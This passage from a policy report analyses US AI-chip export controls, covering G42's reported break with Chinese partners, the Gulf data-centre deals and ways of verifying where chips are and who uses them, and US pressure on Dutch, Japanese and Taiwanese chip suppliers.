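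G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, studied in Hawaii and worked for an American software company. In 2015 Xiao moved to the UAE to run the AI division of DarkMatter, a firm that helped the Emirati authorities spy on activists and journalists. DarkMatter broke up after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. Xiao has since given up US citizenship for Emirati citizenship.

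Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei provided G42's technology infrastructure. During the pandemic, G42 worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI on a large Covid testing centre. In 2022 it launched 42XFund, a $10 billion fund based in Shanghai, according to EnterpriseAM. The fund bought a stake in ByteDance worth more than $100 million. G42 also held shares in Honor and xFusion, both formerly part of Huawei.

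The Decoder reported that US officials feared American technology could reach China through G42. A company that bought thousands of Nvidia chips and ran them alongside Huawei equipment might let a Chinese partner use them, or Chinese engineers might gain access without the company's help.

### The pressure of 2023 and early 2024

The fullest account of the negotiations is a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* summarises. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the Emirates had to choose a side. When the sheikh visited the United States in June, American officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he agreed to them.

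Officials had also discussed putting G42 on the Entity List, which would have cut it off from American technology. Refusing could therefore have left G42 worse off than it was before the demand, so the demand was coercive even though it came with an offer of chips.

The October 2023 licence requirement gave BIS a second source of leverage, because it could delay applications even if it expected to approve them. The requirement covered the UAE because the country was in Country Group D:4, a US list of countries that raise missile-technology concerns. One Emirati official complained to CSIS researchers about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors", since the list also included Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen.

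The dispute became public in November, when the New York Times reported on the American pressure and G42's Chinese ties. Xiao said at first that he hadn't finished reading the story, but the following week he told the Financial Times that G42 would stop using Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, according to Fortune (2023).

A month later, on 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to consider blacklisting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates. He wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February for any company that Commerce decided not to list.

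Gallagher's letter, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), alleges that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. Some of the evidence is specific, such as the name of a Beijing company where Xiao was executive director and BIS's blacklisting of BGI subsidiaries in March 2023. Other links are much looser, including one that runs from G42 through a joint research project to a scientist who had left the University of California and set up a laboratory with the Chinese science ministry. The letter warns that American hardware was at "significant risk for diversion" but doesn't identify any hardware that G42 had diverted.

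Xiao had already announced the break with China, so the letter can't have caused it. But the letter may have helped the officials negotiating with Abu Dhabi by making blacklisting look more likely if G42 went back on its word. The Biden administration never blacklisted the company.

By then the White House had asked the CIA for its own assessment. The agency sent a senior officer, John Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. Gannon collected information about G42 and also told the Emiratis what Washington expected, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. When American intelligence contradicted one of Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

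This was an efficient way to get results, but it made them harder to trust. A company that is told which violation was found can correct it, or can learn what the inspector is able to see and hide the next violation better. The published accounts don't show which G42 did.

### What G42 gave up and what it got

The removal of Huawei equipment is the best-supported part of the break. Microsoft officials told CSIS that Microsoft staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers removing and discarding the equipment. Microsoft wasn't a neutral source, because it wanted export licences for its own project with G42, but the Wall Street Journal also reported the removal.

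The value of the hardware G42 gave up is less certain. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, while the Wall Street Journal reported $150 million of Huawei equipment. The two figures may measure different things, since the larger one includes other Chinese suppliers and may be based on the original price. Another G42 representative conceded that much of the equipment had already lost much of its value, so the company's loss was probably well below $2 billion.

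Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The money may have been the less important part of the reward. G42 executives told CSIS that they had originally wanted a partnership, not capital. An American partner that the White House trusted gave G42 a route to Nvidia chips.

G42 and Microsoft also signed what Microsoft (2024) calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the agreement is between the two companies, which developed it "in close consultation" with the American and Emirati governments and gave both governments assurances. According to Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*, the New York Times reported that the deal required G42 to divest from China and remove Chinese equipment. G42 is reportedly barred from using Microsoft's services or AI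 chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

The arrangement made Microsoft responsible for much of the day-to-day supervision. Microsoft has engineers on site and can withhold its services, which gives it more practical control than a government with one export control officer in the country. But it earns money from the partnership, so it has a reason to overlook small breaches. The US government kept its own check by requiring an export licence for each large shipment of chips.

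In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal "generally a positive development" because it offered G42 an alternative to Huawei, according to Fast Company Middle East. Washington reportedly did not approve the first chip licences until late 2024, for a facility that Microsoft operated. G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, were building three sites for Microsoft with room for a total of about 80,000 to 90,000 H100s.

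### Where the Chinese shares went

In February 2024 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China". Five months later Bloomberg reported that a new Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over management of the fund, which still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. G42 had passed the shares to a sister company, since Lunate is part of International Holding Company, a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon and mostly owned by G42's parent, Royal Group.

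A G42 spokesman referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, which didn't respond. The transfer may not have broken any promise, because the exact terms G42 agreed to for its Chinese assets aren't public. It would satisfy a demand that G42 itself hold no Chinese shares, but it left Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interest in Chinese technology companies in place.

The shares probably mattered less than the equipment for controlling compute. A small stake in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, though it gives the data centre's chairman a reason to want the company, one of the largest foreign renters of Nvidia chips, to do well. The episode is more worrying for what it suggests about future promises, because G42 announced a complete divestment without saying where the assets had gone.

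Huawei also stayed in the UAE. In February 2024, while G42 was removing Huawei's equipment, the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei that covered infrastructure including data centres. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's sites. CSIS advises American officials to ask what the UAE is doing about companies other than G42, though it doesn't claim that these ties gave Huawei access to Microsoft's sites.

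Emirati officials were fairly open about the limits of their break with China. One told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology, in an isolated part of the economy. Another said a complete break was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023.

CSIS's evidence is limited because its researchers spoke mainly to Emirati officials and executives of the two companies. The UAE embassy suggested some of the interviewees, and the UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs. The researchers were nonetheless openly sceptical, and concluded that the transfer to Lunate looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment.

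### The missile allegation

The most serious allegation became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, which passed it to the Chinese military. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, the technology was meant to improve the air force's PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. These reportedly outrange some American equivalents.

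This rests on a newspaper's account of secret intelligence, and the agencies have not published the evidence. The account does not make clear whether the transfer was illegal or whether G42 knew how the Chinese military would use the technology, which reportedly included software for optimising a missile's flight. It is also unclear whether the technology was American or G42's own, which matters because US export law might not have covered software that G42 developed itself. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, a partisan report about President Trump's dealings with the UAE, calls it American, while Middle East Eye, summarising the same newspaper story, describes it only as G42's.

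The intelligence dates from the year before Estevez's ultimatum, so it can't show that G42 broke its later promises. If accurate, it shows that the fears behind the ultimatum were reasonable. It also makes the Biden administration's decision to bargain look riskier, since officials who knew of the intelligence would have been offering chips to a company they believed had already helped the Chinese military.

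G42 presents itself as a company with nothing to hide. Xiao offered the Americans access to its data centres and employees, and one executive told CSIS that G42 was "just collateral damage" in the competition with China. In July 2026, after new criticism, Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud business Core42, called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

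China's state-run Global Times (环球时报) also defended G42. According to its article *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), the Wall Street Journal's investigation showed that American spies had found only normal business ties, and that G42 got its chips after replacing Chinese equipment with equipment from the American company Cisco. The first claim is hard to reconcile with other summaries of the investigation, which say American intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises.

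None of these allegations involves G42 shipping Nvidia chips to China. The American demand was mainly preventive, and nobody can count the chip leaks and rentals it may have prevented. Removing Huawei's equipment took no compute away from Chinese developers, but Huawei lost a rich customer.

### Why the leverage worked

Washington had to persuade very few people, because Sheikh Tahnoon chaired G42, controlled its parent company and advised the president on national security. He could accept the demands and have them carried out. Malaysia's trade minister, by contrast, had to deal with a parliament, several other agencies and more than a hundred data-centre projects with different owners. But the concentration of power in the UAE also made it easy to move the Chinese shares from one of the sheikh's companies to another.

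The United States also had leverage over G42 because Chinese firms could not supply AI chips comparable to American ones in the numbers G42 wanted. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that the American technological lead was the main reason they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology. The UAE had chosen Huawei for its 5G mobile networks, where the Americans had less to offer.

The UAE also gave up little, since G42's Huawei equipment was ageing and the country kept its trade with China. Beijing did not publicly complain about the equipment's removal, although it has retaliated against other countries for similar decisions. CSIS suggests that China and the UAE may have had a quiet understanding. A simpler explanation is that China didn't want to push a major trading partner further towards Washington.

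The UAE had some leverage because American officials feared that refusing it American chips would send it back to Huawei. In June 2024, at Sheikh Tahnoon's house outside Washington, Xiao gave American officials a presentation on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and argued that the United States could lose its lead without G42's help. The officials began arguing with one another while the Emiratis watched. According to the Wall Street Journal, the debate in Washington gradually shifted from whether to help the UAE become an AI centre to how quickly and on what terms.

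G42 has kept looking for other suppliers, including the chip designers Cerebras and Qualcomm, but both are American and subject to the same export controls. Because G42 needs new chips every year, Washington has been able to make further demands. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Washington made unlimited purchases conditional on G42 becoming an American company.

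## The Gulf data-centre deals: chips in return for conditions

In May 2025 the United States promised the UAE far more AI chips than it had ever licensed there, in return for safeguards against diversion and Emirati investment in American data centres. Saudi Arabia got a looser arrangement of the same kind. Few of the UAE's chips had arrived by July 2026, when BIS stopped requiring licences for G42's purchases and so removed the conditions it would have attached to them.

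### What Washington promised and what has arrived

The centrepiece is an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building it with American partners. The National (2025) reported an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation that five gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s. That is equivalent to about 6 million H100s, or three times the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply China had within its borders at the end of 2025.

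The agreement reportedly lets the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them going directly to G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). At that rate, the campus would take five years to fill.

Deliveries have been much slower. BIS's first licences under the deal covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. That would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The UAE's ambassador said the first batch reached his country in May 2026, a year after the announcement, but did not say how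 many chips it contained.

In late October 2026 G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). By Heim's ratio, that would power about 100,000 B200s, the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s. This first stage would equal about a quarter of all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad.

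Humain's plans are further from completion. It received some Blackwell chips in December 2025 and plans a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI. It has said it will buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Business Recorder values 35,000 Blackwells at about $1 billion, so 600,000 would cost about $17 billion. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for its data centres.

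### The conditions

Commerce has published some of the terms for the UAE, while others have appeared only in press reports.

**Who may operate the chips (published).** In the May 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would "operate the data centers". G42's reported share of the chips suggests this was never a complete ban on Emirati operators. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register lists who can receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence: government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Emirati state-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify unless BIS approves them separately.

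**Who may rent the chips (partly published).** Commerce announced that the campus's compute was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rent compute to many other customers. The two governments promised only to work together on checking those customers' identities. Just Security reports that BIS had limited Chinese remote access through export licences, so the limits lapsed for shipments that no longer needed a licence. The worldwide control on rented chips seems to have closed most of that gap in November, though a Chinese company can still rent amounts below the control's threshold.

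**Chinese equipment and staff (reported).** The UAE agreed to "cut AI ties with China", according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The phrase could mean anything from removing Huawei servers, which G42 had already done, to selling shares in ByteDance. Neither the May 2025 announcement nor the July 2026 rule bars Chinese equipment or Chinese engineers from the campus.

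**Investment in the United States (published in outline).** The UAE promised to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in American data centres, and it reaffirmed this in July 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Commerce reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges. This condition is a payment for access to chips rather than a safeguard, since investing in American data centres does nothing to stop chips leaving the UAE.

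The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals for G42 and Humain required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the details have not been published. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still discussing the requirements with the companies when Commerce announced the approvals. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the requirements declined to give Bloomberg any details. Humain still needs licences, so BIS can keep attaching such requirements to its purchases.

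G42 has until April 2027 to become a US company. Its licence-free status expires automatically then unless BIS decides otherwise, which gives BIS one strong source of leverage. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The rule doesn't define a US company, so BIS can apply the requirement strictly or leniently.

### Checking where the chips are

An inspector in the Gulf has to establish whether the chips are still there and who is using them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that could be ready within about a year. Its ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these methods against determined smugglers. The table combines some similar methods.

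| Method | Rating | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Direct sales to banned customers | Forged papers, later resale |
| On-site inspection | High | Missing chips | Convincing replicas |
| Video inspection | Medium | Missing chips, at lower cost | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random return requests | High | Chips that have left the country | Swapped serial numbers |
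| Location from response delay | High | Running chips in the wrong place | Chips in transit or storage |
| Customer screening and audits of it | Medium | Hidden links to banned companies | Owners missing from the databases |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Implausible orders | Well-chosen front companies |
| Audits of compute supplied | Medium | Customers who exceed a limit | Work split among several providers |

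In an on-site inspection, officials compare serial numbers on a sample of chips with the export records. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that smugglers tried to defeat this check by putting manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run. They also need to know how many should be there, but BIS's export records show cumulative shipments rather than current stock.

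Random return requests would let BIS check chips without a visit. BIS would choose serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A small sample would be enough to catch large-scale diversion. If 5 percent of G42's 35,000 chips had gone to China, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. But BIS would first have to build a registry of who owns each chip.

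Location checks based on response delay rely on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message, uses the key to confirm which chip answered, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Abu Dhabi, the chip cannot be in China. An operator who slows the reply only makes the chip look farther away, which would be suspicious. Taking control of the trusted server is a more serious attack.

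This method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is developing similar software, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

### Checking who uses them

None of these location checks would detect a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Abu Dhabi. The operator can only detect this by knowing its customers and keeping records of what they use.

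An audit can estimate a customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used, and the running time. The auditor then compares the result with billing records. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from settings where nobody tried to disguise the work. The software also wouldn't reveal whether a customer in Singapore was acting for one in Beijing, so the audits depend on reliable identity checks.

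Meters built into the chips could record computation without relying on the operator's records. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful. Much of the first Abu Dhabi hardware would be obsolete by then.

G42 is developing its own assurance framework. It is meant to make the use of compute more transparent across Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI, critical minerals and supply chains in which the UAE takes part. The framework addresses the question that location checks can't answer, but G42 would be designing the rules for checking its own business. The framework would be much more convincing if outside auditors could see the raw billing and usage records and report problems directly to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald favour accredited private auditors in general, because BIS has too few staff to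 do the checking.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of verification for advanced chips exported to any country. It would therefore cover G42's purchases, even though they no longer need a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose among several methods, including delay-based location checks and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be surprise audits. This is a good objection because an operator with a month's notice would have time to set up replicas.

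The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes another option, which is potentially weaker. It would let a US-headquartered company periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce found that the company had secure control of them. That makes sense for Microsoft, but if the final law includes this option, G42 might be able to vouch for its own chips after it becomes an American company.

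The bill is not yet law, but its prospects are good. In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval negotiators needed to attach three export-control bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was due within days, and negotiators could still change the verification rules.

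### The dispute over the deals

Supporters argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that the United States should want them to run on American chips and cloud services. Lutnick presented the campus as a way to extend American technology to an important partner. Even Just Security, which criticises the July 2026 rule, accepts the case for these ties, since the Gulf states have cheap energy and will probably keep investing in AI. But the United States benefits only if the US government and American companies can rely on the Gulf's compute in a crisis.

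The argument about keeping Huawei out is weaker in the short run because good Chinese chips are in short supply. Without an American deal, the UAE would probably have had much less compute.

Critics object that the chips are scarce. The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would be about 1.25 million H100e if all of them were B200s. According to King's figures, worldwide sales from 2022 to 2025 were about 20 million H100e, so each year's quota would equal about 6 percent of that four-year total. The objection is weaker because some of the chips would serve American companies in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would still get a share of its own.

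Just Security's main criticism is that the July 2026 rule gave away control over compute for very little, because the UAE made no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia. BIS's stated reasons included the UAE's support in the war with Iran. If Washington rewards military help with chips, it has less to offer in return for customer checks. Just Security also expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment.

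The UAE could also gain leverage over the United States. It needs new American chips every year, but American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi need Emirati land, power and permits. Cutting off chip exports to the UAE would hurt Microsoft and OpenAI as well as G42, and they would probably lobby against it.

Critics also suspect that private interests influenced the terms. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security suggests that these ties may have helped the UAE, but it does not show that anyone traded chips for the investment. Publishing the security conditions would make the deals easier to judge on their merits.

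### War damage and dispersal

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made the Gulf a riskier place to put compute. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's armed forces released a video in April that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

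The war has weakened the commercial case too. According to a model that Just Security describes, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States before the war. The model gives lower returns in the UAE than in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs (excluding the computing equipment) and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital cost.

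The UAE has responded by revising the plan for the campus. Sources told Reuters in September that the first gigawatt would go ahead with added protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Dispersing the chips would protect them from missiles but make them harder to inspect. American officials would have to visit many sites instead of one, and the UAE would have good military reasons to restrict access to some of them. A missile strike could also give a dishonest operator an excuse for missing chips, because it would be hard to establish how many a burnt-out hall had held.

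## The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea: pressing the suppliers

China has relied on machines from the Netherlands and Japan, fabrication in Taiwan and memory from South Korea to make its own AI chips. Washington has pressed governments or companies in all four places to cut these supplies. Partly as a result, China's output of AI chips is still small. But China bought a lot of equipment before the controls took effect, and Huawei obtained at least two million AI chip dies from TSMC through other companies. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines.

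### What China can't yet replace

The hardest step in chipmaking to replace is lithography, which uses light to print a circuit on a silicon wafer. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best of its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, but every extra pass takes time and spoils some chips.

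In December 2025, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was still stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020 (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reportedly work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working chips.

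Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and others that etch them or add new layers. Chinese toolmakers have made more progress in etching than in lithography, where domestic production meets about 1 percent of China's needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's main producer of the memory chips used in HBM, relies heavily on ASML's machines, so China's memory shortage is partly due to a shortage of those machines.

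### How the Netherlands came to match American controls

In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and the Dutch government issued an export licence. The first Trump administration wanted to stop the sale but had no clear legal way to do it. US export rules covered a foreign machine going to China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value, and Reuters later reported that the ASML machine fell below that threshold. American officials lobbied the Dutch for months instead. In July 2019 they gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had just expired, and the Dutch government didn't renew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

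Washington asked for more after October 2022, when its new controls on chipmaking machines applied to American companies but not to ASML or Tokyo Electron. American toolmakers stood to lose business to them. On 27 January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States to introduce controls of their own. The three governments didn't publish the terms of the understanding.

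Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September, although ASML had licences to keep delivering some until the end of the year. Shortly before that deadline, the Dutch government partly withdrew one of the licences, reportedly after American officials had asked ASML to cancel some deliveries.

In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for Chinese factories that made advanced chips. BIS lowered the 25 percent threshold to zero, so that any controlled American part brought a machine under US rules. The zero threshold didn't apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands added both models to its own control list, and ASML then applied for licences from the Dutch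 government instead of the US government.

The Dutch had regained the power to decide individual cases by accepting the American view of which machines to control. BIS took the same approach when it widened the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, exempting the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan.

If the Dutch had ignored the request in 2019, they would have lost some American goodwill. By 2024, ignoring a request would have meant losing control over exports by their own largest technology company, control they had held before the first request. The later requests were therefore coercive, although the governments were allies and the tone was mostly polite.

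In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both introduced export controls on goods not covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Cold War committee CoCom. CSIS therefore overstates the obstacle when it argues that Dutch and Japanese law don't allow such controls. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so new controls on China have to be national ones. Each government then has to defend its decision to Beijing on its own.

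### What China bought before the controls took effect

The Dutch controls began almost 11 months after the American ones, and ASML's last licences for the newer DUV machines ran out almost 15 months after the American controls. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. In the third quarter of 2023, just as the Dutch controls began, the share was 46 percent.

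Some of this was ordinary business. ASML was working through a backlog of Chinese orders while customers elsewhere delayed theirs, and many of the machines make chips for cars and appliances. But Chinese companies also bought heavily from other toolmakers. In October 2025 the House committee on China reported that they had spent $38 billion with the world's five largest in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Much of this spending was legal because the three countries' controls didn't cover the same machines and buyers.

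The buying has since slowed. CSIS puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 27 percent in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026, according to Faisal.

These purchases made maintenance the next dispute. A lithography machine needs spare parts and regular adjustment, often by ASML's own engineers. From 2024 American officials pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing advanced machines in China, but in late 2026 ASML still had contracts to service them. Ending maintenance would reduce the chipmaking capacity China already has, whereas most controls on suppliers only limit how fast that capacity can grow.

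### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would make the American method compulsory. The version introduced in April 2026 would ban exports of DUV machines to all of China and restrict five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill later that month. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Mast overstates the case, because China makes plenty of ordinary chips and some AI chips with machines it already has.

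The substitute text offered in the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out a sequence:

- Within 90 days, US agencies identify "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. One test is whether China can produce a comparable machine in high volume.
- Meanwhile the agencies ask allied governments to control those machines for all of China, to presume denial for sales to the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing there.
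- By day 240 the agencies either certify that every allied supplier has complied or give Congress a list of those that haven't. The Commerce Department can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
- Commerce then has to impose American controls on machines from the countries on the list.
- It may lift the controls for a country that later complies, but has to restore them if that country weakens its rules.

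According to reports, the version going into the annual defence bill gives allies 150 days, as the original bill did. The committee's text covers nearly every modern foreign machine, because it applies to any that contains controlled American content or even a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. Another clause forbids extensions that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, so protecting American toolmakers is one of the bill's aims.

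The Dutch government has fought the bill for months. In June two cabinet members visited Washington, the second such visit in a short time (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 26 November trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

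Sjoerdsma's plan has a better chance than it appears to. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law, and President Trump wants good relations with China. The committee's text leaves little room to miss a deadline, but it lets the administration choose the machines and judge whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones. A friendly administration could accept weaker controls, but ASML would remain exposed because a later one could demand stricter ones.

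The bill looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal, according to Reiners. Dutch ministers had no part in that scandal and could do little about its effect on Congress, but they may have won a concession on maintenance. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the maintenance rules. An earlier version of the bill banned ASML from servicing restricted machines, while the revised version would allow it with American permission.

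Reiners also points out that European governments don't share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, and that Europe benefits when Chinese models compete with closed American ones. A government that complies only under pressure has little reason to look for loopholes in its own controls. Washington would then have to find them itself, and CSIS reports that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

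### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

TSMC had to stop making chips for Huawei in 2020, when the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's suppliers. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit) inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. The 910B has one main die for computing, and its successor, the 910C, has two.

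TSMC had officially made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Blablová and Rahman. It stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed all the rules. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than two million dies to Huawei shell companies, while McGuire puts the number at nearly three million in 2023 and 2024.

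Going by 16-bit speed, a 910B equals about 0.38 of an H100, so two to three million dies could provide roughly 760,000 to 1.1 million H100e. The real contribution is probably lower, because Huawei will have lost some dies in packaging and lacked memory for others. Still, this one failure at a supplier may have given China as much compute as all the finished chips smuggled in by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100e.

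Washington made its first demands directly to TSMC, ordering it in November 2024 to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. A US investigation could also lead to a fine of over $1 billion. In January 2025 BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which applies to factories that make chips for other companies and to the firms that package those chips.

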